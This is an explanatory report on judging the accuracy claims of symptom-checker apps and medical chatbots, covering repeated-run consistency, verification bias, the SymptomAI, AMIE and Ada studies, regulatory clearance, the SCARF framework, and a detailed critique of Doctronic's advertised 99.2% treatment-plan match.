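Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested how often a model changes its advice when it receives the same message again. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, they gave the 45 RepVig cases to 22 OpenAI models ten times each. The model o4-mini-high gave the right advice in some runs and the wrong advice in others for 20 of the 45 cases. At the other extreme, GPT-4.5-preview got each case either right every time or wrong every time.

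The best model, o1-mini, was right in 74% of its runs. Always recommending a doctor's visit would have scored 67% on these cases. The paper counts o1-mini's 450 runs as separate cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 78%. Counting them as only 45 cases widens the interval to 59% to 84%.

The researchers also tried combining the ten replies to each case. Taking a majority vote lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. Counting a case as correct if any of the ten replies was right raised accuracy by nine points, but a user can't apply that rule without already knowing the answer. Taking the least urgent of the ten replies raised accuracy by four points, because the models were usually too cautious. That rule would be dangerous in practice, and it looked harmless here only because just two of the cases were emergencies.

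A user normally asks once and gets one reply, so an average over ten runs can hide a serious risk. Suppose a chatbot sends a heart attack patient to the emergency department in seven runs out of ten. A table would show 70% accuracy, but three in ten such patients would get the wrong advice. Testers should report both the average and the number of cases that produced unsafe advice in any run. Consistency isn't enough either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Xiao and colleagues point out about their own consistency scores.

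### The product, the model and the next update

A tester who uses a language model through its programming interface (API) can choose the model and some of its settings. A consumer product adds hidden instructions, safety features and sometimes memory or web search, and it may send different questions to different models. A result for a model tested through the API therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the product, even if the two share a name.

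Hidden instructions alone can greatly affect a model's score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious and how urgent a problem was. It scored 90.0% on the 60 vignettes, compared with 74.2% to 86.7% in the four main formats. The 90.0% comes from a single run, but a company could quickly make a similar change to its product without changing the model.

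Both ways of testing have limits. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the ChatGPT Health website, so they tested what users saw but couldn't control the settings. They also recorded only one reply for each variant and didn't try other prompts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used APIs because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. Their results can show that the headline figure isn't typical of leading models, but not that it is wrong for ChatGPT Health itself. On the basic version of the 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%.

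Xiao and colleagues tested three chatbots through their public websites and could verify only the model name on the screen. The companies could have changed the underlying version or its instructions between the two rounds of questions, so the researchers didn't claim that chance alone caused the differences between rounds.

AI models keep changing after a study ends. The models Bean tested were out of date before the paper appeared, about 16 months after the last conversation. However, updates do not always improve the advice. Kopka and colleagues found no overall gain in accuracy from older to newer OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2 in January 2026. Most of the models recognized both emergencies in all ten runs, but GPT-5 missed an emergency in two or three of its 20 emergency runs, depending on the setting. The share of errors that were overcautious fell from 100% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 69%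 with o4-mini-high, then rose to 99% with GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode.

An old result, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about the current version. A vendor that wants to keep advertising an accuracy figure should rerun the test after each major update, on cases its developers haven't seen, and publish the date and version with the result.

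## Testing on real patients

Clinical validation means testing an app with patients in the setting where they will use it, against confirmed diagnoses or health outcomes. It takes longer and costs more than typing in vignettes, and most advertised accuracy figures are not based on it.

### From written cases to health outcomes

Evidence for an app can build up in four steps, from written cases to effects on health.

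| What the test uses | Question it answers | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Does the app give the right answer when it has the relevant facts? | Top-3 accuracy, triage accuracy |
| Patients with confirmed diagnoses | Does it give the right answer when ill people describe their own symptoms? | The same measures, plus sensitivity and specificity |
| Users' decisions | Do people seek more suitable care than they would have without the app? | Visits and stays at home, compared with a control group |
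| Health outcomes | Are users healthier, or less often harmed? | Deaths, complications, hospital admissions |

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A user may ignore a correct diagnosis, or follow good advice and recover no faster because the illness would have passed anyway. Bean and colleagues tested real users on invented illnesses, so their experiment couldn't show what sick people would have done.

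*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (Fraser, Crossland and colleagues, 2023) divides a single use of an app into four parts. The patient has to operate the app, the app has to collect the medical history, the algorithm has to produce a diagnosis and triage advice, and the patient has to understand the result and act on it. An accuracy figure covers only the parts the study included.

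### When only some diagnoses are known

A vignette comes with a correct diagnosis, but a real user's diagnosis is unknown until a doctor makes one, and many users never see a doctor. If researchers know the true diagnoses of only some users, and those users differ from the rest, the results are distorted, which is called verification bias.

Suppose 1,000 people use an app that looks for one serious illness, and 50 of them have it. The app flags 40 of the 50, and also 95 of the 950 healthy users, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Most people who get a warning see a doctor, so 80% of the flagged users find out for certain whether they have the illness, but only 10% of the others do. The researchers can count only the users whose diagnosis was confirmed in this way, whether ill or healthy.

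| | All 1,000 users | Users with a confirmed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 40 | 32 |
| Ill, not flagged | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy, flagged | 95 | 76 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 855 | about 86 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 97% |
| Specificity | 90% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

The data leave out nine of the ten patients the app missed, so sensitivity looks nearly perfect. They also leave out most of the healthy people it correctly cleared, which makes specificity look terrible. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 97% sensitivity. The positive predictive value doesn't change, because it depends only on flagged users, and in this example the ill and the healthy among them were equally likely to get a diagnosis.

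If researchers know what share of each group got a diagnosis, they can try to correct the bias. Dividing 32 by 0.8 gives the original 40, and dividing 1 by 0.1 gives the original 10. But the estimate of missed patients depends on a single person. If two missed patients had seen a doctor, the corrected sensitivity would be 67%, and if none had, it would be 100%. The correction also assumes that the unflagged people who see a doctor are no sicker than those who stay home, which is unlikely.

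It is safer to find out what was wrong with everyone, or at least with a random sample of the people the app cleared. This is easiest in a hospital, where nearly every patient leaves with a diagnosis. In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, for example, 450 patients in Erlangen, Germany, each used both apps, and six raters compared the apps' suggestions with the discharge diagnosis.

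Hospital patients have already decided to seek care, which is a drawback when testing an app meant for use at home. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* gives a practical reason for testing on them anyway. Few people at home are acutely ill at any moment, so a community study would need a very large sample to include enough who are.

### Google's SymptomAI study

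Google ran a study of that size from June 2025 to April 2026, in which Fitbit users in the United States could describe their symptoms to SymptomAI, an experimental chatbot inside the Fitbit app. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) report in *SymptomAI* that 40,000 people enrolled and 13,917 finished at least one conversation. The researchers all worked at Google. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since succeeded.

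The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five interview styles:

- In the base style, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot.
- In the fixed style, the chatbot asked a set list of standard medical questions, such as where the pain was, when it began and what made it worse.
- In the flexible style, it covered the same topics in its own words and could skip irrelevant ones.
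- In two dynamic styles, it chose its own questions. One version updated its list of possible illnesses after every reply, and the other gave a list only at the end.

Participants saw SymptomAI's suggestions and could then report a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Those who hadn't yet seen a provider got a reminder two weeks later. A usable diagnosis was reported by 1,228 people. It was among the chatbot's first five suggestions for 72.6% of them and its first suggestion for 43.2%.

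The 72.6% figure is based on 1,228 cases, which gives a narrow 95% interval of 70% to 75%. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each diagnosis matched. Physicians also checked some of the cases, and when Gemini disagreed with them, it was usually more lenient, so the true figure may be a little lower.

Breda and colleagues also ran Gemini on two sets of written cases, which proved easier than real complaints. Its top-5 accuracy was 91.5% on 50 symptom checker vignettes and 81.6% on 301 difficult published cases. Gemini scored 19 percentage points lower on the Fitbit conversations than on the vignettes, even though the conversations averaged 748 words and the vignettes 78. Some of the participants' answers contained little information. One participant began with "Fatigue", answered a list of follow-up questions with "Headache", and later added that the fatigue had lasted about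 a year. The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder.

### The 91% who reported no diagnosis

The 1,228 people with a usable diagnosis make up 9% of those who finished a conversation and 3% of those who enrolled. Breda and colleagues tested whether they differed from the other participants. Age and weight were similar, but women made up 77% of this group, compared with 68% of all participants. The mix of illnesses that SymptomAI suggested differed only slightly. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict who would report a diagnosis. It scored 0.591, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They concluded that there was no detectable selection bias across demographics.

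These tests make a large demographic difference unlikely, but they can't rule out verification bias. The accuracy figure would be biased if SymptomAI was right more or less often for people who reported a diagnosis than for the 12,689 who didn't, and nobody knows what was wrong with that second group. Comparing the two groups' illnesses doesn't help much, because the comparison used SymptomAI's first suggestion for each person, whether or not it was correct.

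The chatbot's advice may also have affected who saw a doctor. Someone who read "pneumonia" had more reason to make an appointment than someone who read "common cold", even if both had pneumonia. If the second person didn't see a doctor, they would be missing from the results, like the nine missed patients in the example above.

So many participants reported no diagnosis that the overall accuracy largely depends on them. If SymptomAI's top-5 accuracy was 50% for this group, it was 52% for all participants. If it was 80% for this group, the overall figure was 79%. Either is possible. People whose colds cleared up in three days may have been easier to diagnose than those who needed a doctor, in which case 72.6% is too low an estimate for all participants.

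Other features of the study probably raised the score. The researchers excluded conversations in which the user typed fewer than ten words and those that a Gemini model classified as impossible to assess. Some participants also already knew their diagnosis when they began. Someone who has had migraines for years is more likely to know which details to mention than someone having their first. Breda and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

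The researchers also checked their results on 1,509 people from a commercial survey panel who didn't need to own a Fitbit. Top-5 accuracy was 77.7% for this group. (One passage of the paper swaps this figure with the 72.6%, but its tables give 77.7%.) The result suggests that SymptomAI's accuracy isn't limited to Fitbit owners. However, the panel members never talked to the chatbot. Early in 2025, they filled in a survey about a recent illness that a professional had already diagnosed, and the researchers rearranged their answers to look like a chat. Because everyone in the group had a diagnosis, the check doesn't measure accuracy for people who didn't get one.

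### SymptomAI against clinicians

Breda and colleagues compared SymptomAI's diagnoses with those of two experienced family physicians for 517 of the conversations. Both physicians read each transcript, with SymptomAI's suggestions blacked out, and listed five possible diagnoses without looking anything up. A third experienced family physician then ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), Google's own summary of the study, reports that SymptomAI's list ranked first in 53.3% of cases. Random ranking would have put it first in a third of cases.

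SymptomAI's lists also contained the reported diagnosis more often than the physicians' did, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This means that for every case in which only the physician's list contained the diagnosis, there were about two and a half in which only SymptomAI's did, not that SymptomAI was 2.56 times as accurate. Its lead came from cases where the physicians were unsure of their answers. Where they felt confident, the two did about equally well.

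According to the paper's appendix, the physicians who judged accuracy learned which list was SymptomAI's after ranking the lists but before checking them for the reported diagnosis. The paper itself describes these physicians as unaware of each list's source. Learning this early probably mattered little, because checking whether a list contains a diagnosis leaves less room for preference than choosing the best list.

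The bigger limitation is that the physicians couldn't ask the patient anything. SymptomAI had chosen the questions in most of the conversations, so the transcripts contained the answers to those questions, and a physician who suspected something else couldn't follow it up. The physicians also couldn't examine anyone, look at a rash or open a medical record. Breda and colleagues expect the effect to be subtle, because SymptomAI was also more accurate than the physicians in conversations that the physicians considered complete. But a physician who considered a transcript complete might still have learned something unexpected by asking more questions.

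The study therefore provides good evidence that SymptomAI interprets its own interviews better than a family doctor reading the same text. It can't show that SymptomAI diagnoses better than a doctor who sees the patient, because the answer key consisted of diagnoses from the participants' own healthcare providers, who would have scored 100% by definition. The study also didn't measure whether SymptomAI sent people to the right level of care.

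### What a guided interview adds

For someone choosing a chatbot, the most useful finding is that SymptomAI was more accurate when it asked for more information. All four interview styles that did this beat the base style, with accuracy 28% higher on average. The two styles built on standard medical questions scored 77.5% combined, compared with 72.1% for the two that let the chatbot choose its questions, but chance could explain that difference.

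Random assignment makes this comparison stronger than the one with physicians, but it doesn't remove every bias. The results include only people who finished a conversation and reported a diagnosis. If long interviews led people with vague complaints to quit, the guided styles would have been left with easier cases.

Breda and colleagues also gave the finished transcripts to later Gemini models, which produced only slightly better lists of possible diagnoses. This suggests that missing information limited accuracy more than weak reasoning did, though the newer models might also have asked better questions if they had conducted the interviews. If a vendor reports a chatbot's accuracy on complete written cases, that figure doesn't measure how well the chatbot gets information from patients.

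### In a clinic and an emergency department

A smaller study avoided the problem of missing diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. The researchers came from Google and the clinic's hospital group. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.

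One hundred patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and 98 of them kept the appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed each patient's records, including later tests and specialists' notes, and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), among its first three suggestions for 73 (75%), and among its first seven for 88 (90%). The 95% interval for the top-three figure runs from 65% to 82%.

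Because all 98 patients had a final diagnosis, verification bias hardly affects these figures. But the final diagnoses weren't fully independent of AMIE. The clinic sent the chat, including AMIE's suggestions, to the treating clinician before the appointment, and a clinician who reads "probably sinusitis" may be more inclined to diagnose sinusitis. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. AMIE tended to be more accurate for those patients, which could be because its suggestions influenced the clinicians or because those patients had simpler illnesses.

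A physician watched every chat over a video link, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, and never had to. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The physician did speak to the patient three times, during the chat or at its end. One was to rule out a possible emergency, one was to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and one was to correct AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for a future one. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The result supports using AMIE under supervision with patients like these, but it doesn't show how safe the chatbot would be for someone alone at home with chest pain.

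The patients in the 2023 study by Fraser and colleagues were more seriously ill. While waiting in an emergency department in Rhode Island, 40 people entered their symptoms into a 2018 version of Ada. In 2023, a research assistant typed the information that Ada had collected into WebMD and two versions of ChatGPT, all now long out of date. Three emergency physicians who had never met the patients also reviewed this information. In the study, the correct diagnosis was the one the treating physician had recorded, and the correct triage level was the one that at least two of the three reviewing physicians chose.

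| | Ada | WebMD | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 | Reviewing physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first (30 patients) | 30% | 40% | 40% | 33% | 47% |
| Correct diagnosis in first three (30 patients) | 63% | 57% | 63% | 50% | 69% |
| Correct triage (37 patients) | 62% | 70% | 59% | 76% | Set the standard |
| Unsafe triage (37 patients) | 14% | 19% | 41% | 22% | Set the standard |

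The physicians' 47% shows how little anyone can conclude from symptoms alone. In the 2016 comparison on vignettes, physicians put the right diagnosis first about 72% of the time. The 80% accuracy a vendor might claim on vignettes may therefore be unattainable for any doctor or app with real emergency patients.

The differences in diagnosis between the apps could easily be due to chance, since their top-1 scores differ by three patients at most. The difference in unsafe advice is clearer, as Ada gave it to 5 patients and ChatGPT 3.5 to 15, though the 95% intervals are still wide (6% to 28% for Ada, 26% to 57% for ChatGPT 3.5). In some of the unsafe cases, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly named a heart attack or a kidney infection but did not recommend urgent care.

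Brown University and a US government health research agency paid for the study. Ada gave technical help with the original data collection but no money. The design still favored Ada in one respect, because the patients answered only Ada's questions. The study also included no patients who could have stayed at home, so it provides little evidence about over-triage.

### What people do after the advice

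Even perfect advice has no effect if people do what they would have done anyway. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed people who used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Before and after the assessment, participants reported what they planned to do. The researchers then used health records and an email survey to find out what participants had done. A panel of physicians judged which level of care would have been most appropriate.

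The study's main result is that 29.8% of participants had planned appropriate care before using Ada, while 64.4% got it in the end. Ada also gave the most appropriate urgency advice in 77.0% of the cases the panel judged. Ada Health's marketing page *Care utilization* advertises another finding, that 38.5% of patients who had planned an emergency department visit chose a lower level of care after one assessment.

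Of the 717 participants whose plans and behavior were both known, however, 96 had planned to go to an emergency department and 152 went, so at least 56 went without having planned to. Some may have been right to go, and others may have become sicker. The 38.5% is correct, but a hospital that expects Ada to reduce emergency visits should also consider the rise from 96 planned visitors to 152 actual ones.

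It's also unclear how much of the improvement in appropriate care came from Ada. Immediately after the assessment, the share of participants with an appropriate plan had risen only from 30.0% to 35.3%. Most of the gain came later, after the app showed buttons for booking a service such as a video consultation. The assessment was followed by an increase in the number of participants who intended to see a specialist, but many ended up with a primary care doctor instead. The booking options or the availability of appointments may have mattered more than Ada's advice.

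The study had no control group, so nobody knows what similar people would have done without the app. The panel may also have been inclined to judge the care that people got as appropriate. It didn't know what patients had planned or what Ada had advised, but it worked from the notes of the actual visit. A doctor who reads about a routine primary care appointment may tend to conclude that primary care was right.

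Missing data is a problem here too. CUF invited 33,746 users, 1,470 enrolled, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did. The 64.4% comes from 382 participants who didn't go to an emergency department. The panel couldn't judge the 50 people who managed their symptoms at home, because they had no medical notes. Anyone who wrongly stayed home would be among those 50 or the 749 whose behavior remained unknown.

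A German federal ministry funded the study, but Ada was closely involved. Ada Health names the first author, Fabienne Cotte, as its Clinical Studies Advisor. According to a copy of the study's registration on the website of Veeva, a software company, the primary endpoints were the appropriateness of Ada's advice and report. Effects on users' behavior were secondary endpoints, but the press release and the advertising present them first.

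A randomized trial in Berlin shows why a control group matters. In *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, who had no part in developing the app, assigned emergency patients with less urgent complaints to use Ada before seeing the doctor or to receive usual care. Without the control group, Ada would have looked like a success, because 40% of the patients who used it thought it had improved their interaction with the doctor and only 2% thought Ada had made it worse.

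But the patients who hadn't used Ada were just as satisfied. On a scale from 0 to 100, average satisfaction with the doctor was 78.5 in the Ada group and 80.8 in the control group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 points worse with Ada to 1 point better, which excludes the 5-point improvement the researchers considered worthwhile. Anxiety didn't differ significantly either, so the trial provided no evidence that symptom checkers alarm people. The trial didn't test whether Ada helped patients choose better care, because they were all at the hospital already.

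The newest trials of chatbots mostly measure how people feel about a visit, or how experts rate the conversation. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Tan, Thompson and colleagues randomly assigned 802 American adults to either a chatbot that prepares people for an appointment or a plain version of the same model. People who used the preparation chatbot felt better prepared, and clinicians rated its conversations higher. But the two sets of ratings weren't significantly correlated, so a conversation that patients rated highly wasn't necessarily one that clinicians rated highly. The trial didn't measure whether the appointments went better.

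A larger trial may come closer to answering that. In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced that Google and the American healthcare provider Included Health would compare AI with standard practice for online patients across the country, once an ethics board approved the study. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) acknowledges that the Boston study can't support claims about how much AMIE improves care because it had no control group.

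### Whether anyone's health improves

Patients care most about health outcomes, but these are the hardest for researchers to measure. McKinney and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing which outcomes a trial should measure. An outcome that the software directly affects, such as the advice a patient receives, is easy to attribute to it. Deaths matter far more but have many other causes.

Serious harm is also rare, so a trial needs many people. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people who search the web about their symptoms are seriously harmed because they delay care, and a good chatbot would halve that rate. A randomized trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than a university clinic could recruit, but a company with as many users as OpenAI could do it.

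Trials can use fewer people if they recruit those at higher risk or count less serious events, such as unplanned hospital admissions. Until a vendor has run such a trial, it can say that its app gives accurate advice, if good evidence supports this, but not that the app saves lives.

### What official clearance shows

Some vendors point to regulatory clearance as proof of quality. Whether an app needs clearance depends largely on what its maker says it is for. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. A disclaimer like OpenAI's, which says ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", can therefore affect which rules apply as well as what users expect.

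The three systems differ in how they treat symptom checkers. In a 2022 policy, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it didn't intend to enforce its device rules on some low-risk software, including simple symptom questionnaires that suggest possible conditions or where to seek care. An app that analyzes a photo of a mole for signs of cancer doesn't fit that description.

The EU's 2017 device regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs an independent assessment before it can carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. Transitional rules have let some older apps stay on sale without this assessment. British rules grew out of earlier EU law, which allowed many makers of symptom checkers to certify their own products. The EU and the UK have been revising their rules, so a buyer should ask which class an app is in now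 and who assessed it.

Clearance is evidence that a maker has met certain legal requirements, which may include quality controls and some testing. It doesn't establish that an app is accurate enough for a particular use. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* describes Ada as a CE-certified medical device, but users can't tell from the certification how often Ada is right. SkinVision was also CE-certified when it did only moderately better than guessing at distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles.

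American clearance seldom involves evidence about patients' health either. Manufacturers often get it by showing that a device is similar enough to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Only 12 had posted results, and only 3 (0.2%) had been studied for outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

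The other 1,354 devices may still be useful, and many had accuracy tests on stored images or records. A search of registries can also miss trials that don't name the device. Most of the devices counted are tools for professionals, such as software that reads scans, so the count is weak evidence about symptom checkers. A radiologist usually checks the results of such software, so an accuracy test may be enough to justify careful use. A consumer app has no such check, which makes evidence about what its users do next more important.

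## Checking one company's claim from start to finish

Researchers have published several checklists for tests of medical software, and a reader can also use them to check an advertised figure.

In January 2026, Kopka and Feufel published the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), a procedure for testing symptom checkers on vignettes. QUADAS-2 is a tool for judging finished studies of diagnostic tests. A reviewer rates the risk of bias in four areas: how the researchers selected the patients, how they ran the test, how they established the correct answers, and whether all the patients went through the same process. Wallace and colleagues used QUADAS-2 to grade the ten studies in their review.

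STARD-AI and CHART, both from 2025, list what researchers should report. STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses, and its list includes where the data came from. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and its list includes the exact model, the prompts and how the replies were judged. A paper can meet either standard and still describe a badly biased test, but readers can then see the bias.

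### The steps in SCARF

A tester following SCARF first defines the decision the app should help with and who will use it, then samples vignettes to match. Two panels of physicians rate the vignettes independently and settle disagreements by discussion. At this stage, the tester also decides which level of care each of the app's possible recommendations will count as.

The second step is to try the cases on a few symptom checkers and drop the uninformative ones. Kopka and Feufel cut the RepVig set from 45 cases to 27 this way. Testers may keep a case that no app solves if it is clinically plausible and physicians can solve it.

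Under SCARF, at least two people enter every vignette into every app. The tester then reports each app's scores and how closely the people's results agreed. If an app's scores are poor, its developers can improve it and test it again. If they are good, the app moves on to testing with people, first in a study in which laypeople use it to make decisions and finally in a clinical trial with real patients.

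SCARF's minimum is 45 vignettes, though Kopka and Feufel would rather have testers calculate the number needed to detect a difference of a given size. They call the minimum pragmatic, because there is no evidence on the best number and one person can write and enter 45 cases in a reasonable time. A score on 45 cases is still imprecise, with a wide confidence interval.

SCARF leaves several questions open. Testers have no standard way to answer an app that asks about something the vignette doesn't cover, or to handle a chatbot that gives different advice each time. It's unclear whether test sets can include atypical cases, since physicians may not agree on the right answers. Kopka and Feufel also question whether "correct" is the best measure of advice given under so much uncertainty, or whether testers should focus on its safety and its effect on demand for care. Because SCARF is about triage,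 a test of diagnosis needs additional rules, such as when to count two diagnoses as the same.

### Doctronic's 99.2%

Doctronic, an American company, runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with clinicians. It advertises that the chatbot's treatment plans "match those of board-certified clinicians 99.2% of the time". The same figure appears on another page of its website under the heading "Accurate Answers", along with the line "We don't just aim for accuracy, we measure it."

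The figure comes from a June 2025 preprint, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), which compared Doctronic's notes with clinicians' notes on the same patients. All eight authors own shares in Doctronic, and seven list no other affiliation. The eighth, co-founder Adam Oskowitz, is also a surgeon at the University of California San Francisco. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) credits the study to the company and "researchers from the University of California San Francisco", which could lead readers to think outsiders took part.

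The authors held shares and defined what counted as a "match", so they stood to gain from a high number, though that doesn't make the result wrong. Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that the preprint was still the only publication about Doctronic's technology and that the company planned peer-reviewed studies for later in the year.

### The 500 patients

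The study covers 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Using consecutive visits stops researchers from picking the cases that went well. But Hayat and colleagues left out visits with incomplete transcripts or missing notes and didn't report how many there were. They also couldn't include people who used the chatbot but never saw a clinician, although the advertisement is also addressed to them.

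The patients were adults with a median age of 39, and 53% had two or more chronic conditions. None of the visits was for an emergency. Doctronic diagnosed about 29% of the patients with a cold, flu, a sore throat, sinus trouble or bronchitis. These illnesses often clear up with rest and painkillers, so two reasonable treatment plans will usually look alike.

The study offers little evidence about dangerous illnesses. Among the diagnoses that occurred more than once, the most alarming were two cases of severely high blood pressure and two of unexplained chest pain. Even if all four treatment plans matched, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate among such patients would run from 51% to 100%.

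Some of the "board-certified clinicians" were advanced practice providers, a group that covers nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rather than doctors. But Doctronic calls the clinicians "board-certified physicians" in its summary of the results.

### What counted as a match

Each patient first chatted with Doctronic, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. Hayat and colleagues had a language model compare the two notes and published its full instructions, so anyone can check what counted as a match.

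Two treatment plans matched if they would lead to similar results for the patient. They could differ in drugs and doses as long as the core approach was similar. They also matched if they agreed on the treatment but only one called for a test first, or if one contained all the key elements of the other plus additional ones. The instructions' examples of mismatches were extreme, such as painkillers in one plan and immediate surgery in the other.

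These rules suit Doctronic, whose plans tend to list several tests and a treatment for each possible result. One patient in the appendix, a 41-year-old woman, had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. Doctronic ranked a viral infection first, but its plan included a strep test and an antibiotic if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, which Doctronic's note doesn't mention, and decided to treat the woman for strep. The top diagnoses differed, but the plans counted as a match.

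That verdict is defensible, because a positive test would have led to an antibiotic either way. But under "Plan", the clinician mainly wrote that they had reviewed the "plan of care from intake" with the patient. "Intake" apparently refers to Doctronic's note, so the model was partly comparing Doctronic's plan with itself.

The rule for matching diagnoses was also loose. Two diagnoses counted as a match if one was a subtype or complication of the other. One example in the instructions pairs "leg swelling" with deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs. A patient with a clot needs prompt treatment but may wait a week if told only that their leg is swollen.

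In other cases the model was too strict. A physician who reviewed the pairs with different top diagnoses found that 36 described the same illness in different words, such as "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis". Counting those as matches would raise agreement on diagnosis from 81% to about 88%.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible treatment plans | 496 of 500 (99.2%) | 98.0% to 99.7% |
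| At least one of the top four diagnoses matched | 477 of 500 (95.4%) | 93% to 97% |
| Same top diagnosis | 405 of 500 (81.0%) | 77% to 84% |
| Average similarity of the two notes | 6.1 out of 10 | Not calculated |

The last row shows the same model's ratings of how similarly a physician would understand the patient's condition from each note. Scores from 4 to 6 meant moderate differences.

### Why more patients wouldn't help

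The claim is based on enough cases for a precise estimate. Each of the 500 visits is a separate encounter, and the interval around 99.2%, by the Wilson formula, is less than two points wide. The same result from 50,000 visits would narrow the interval to between 99.1% and 99.3%, but it wouldn't change what "match" means.

Changing the definition of a match has a far larger effect. If a match had required the same top diagnosis as well as a compatible plan, the score would have been at most 81%. The top diagnoses differed in 95 visits, but only four pairs of treatment plans failed to match, so the plans still counted as matching in at least 91 of those 95 visits.

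Hayat and colleagues cite a study with a very different result. In 461 virtual urgent care visits, an AI system from another company, K Health, agreed with clinicians in only 56.8% of cases. Yet expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases, and the clinicians' in 67.1%. The two studies' agreement figures aren't comparable, because the studies defined agreement differently and covered different patients. But K Health's result shows that an AI system can disagree with clinicians often and still give good advice.

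### Who judged the match

Hayat and colleagues used an OpenAI model they call GPT-4.0 as the judge. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Human reviewers checked a random sample of note pairs while the team was developing the instructions, but the paper doesn't report how often these reviewers agreed with the model.

Later, one physician reviewed only the pairs whose top diagnoses the model had scored as different, so this check could uncover false mismatches but not false matches. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because 405 matches out of 500 leave 95 mismatches, but the physician reviewed 97.

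The physician preferred Doctronic's note in 35 of those 97 cases and the clinician's in nine. The diagnoses were the same in 36, and the physician couldn't decide in the other 17. Chance is unlikely to explain a split of 35 to nine, but the physician could tell which notes were Doctronic's, because they all looked alike. Doctronic nevertheless says on its website that the evaluators didn't know which notes came from which source.

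The printed instructions don't cover two other claims in the paper. The authors describe the 496 matching plans as consistent with medical guidelines, but the instructions for comparing plans mention neither guidelines nor safety. They also report that Doctronic never invented a diagnosis or treatment that the transcript didn't support. None of the four printed prompts told the model to check for this, and the authors don't say who did.

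### What the clinicians had already read

The clinicians received Doctronic's note before they met the patient. They were free to ask more questions and reach their own conclusions, but the note may have swayed them, as AMIE's suggestions may have swayed the clinicians in Boston. Under QUADAS-2, this would count as a high risk of bias, because whoever sets the correct answer shouldn't know the test result.

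The effect could be large. Suppose clinicians working alone would have chosen a compatible plan for 85% of the patients, and reading the note led them to agree in 90% of the remaining cases. Agreement would then rise to 98.5% without any improvement in the chatbot. Nobody knows how large the effect really is, but the company could measure it by withholding the note from a random half of its clinicians. Hayat and colleagues recommend testing clinicians who haven't seen the note.

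Nobody followed up the patients, and a mistake that Doctronic and the clinician shared counted as a match. The paper states that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy", which is the opposite of what the website's heading suggests.

A mismatch doesn't prove that Doctronic was wrong either. One 42-year-old patient had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. Doctronic suggested kidney stones or a kidney infection and recommended urine tests and a scan, while the clinician advised ibuprofen and watching for other symptoms. The model scored the plans as a mismatch, but the reviewing physician preferred Doctronic's note. The study didn't establish what was wrong with her.

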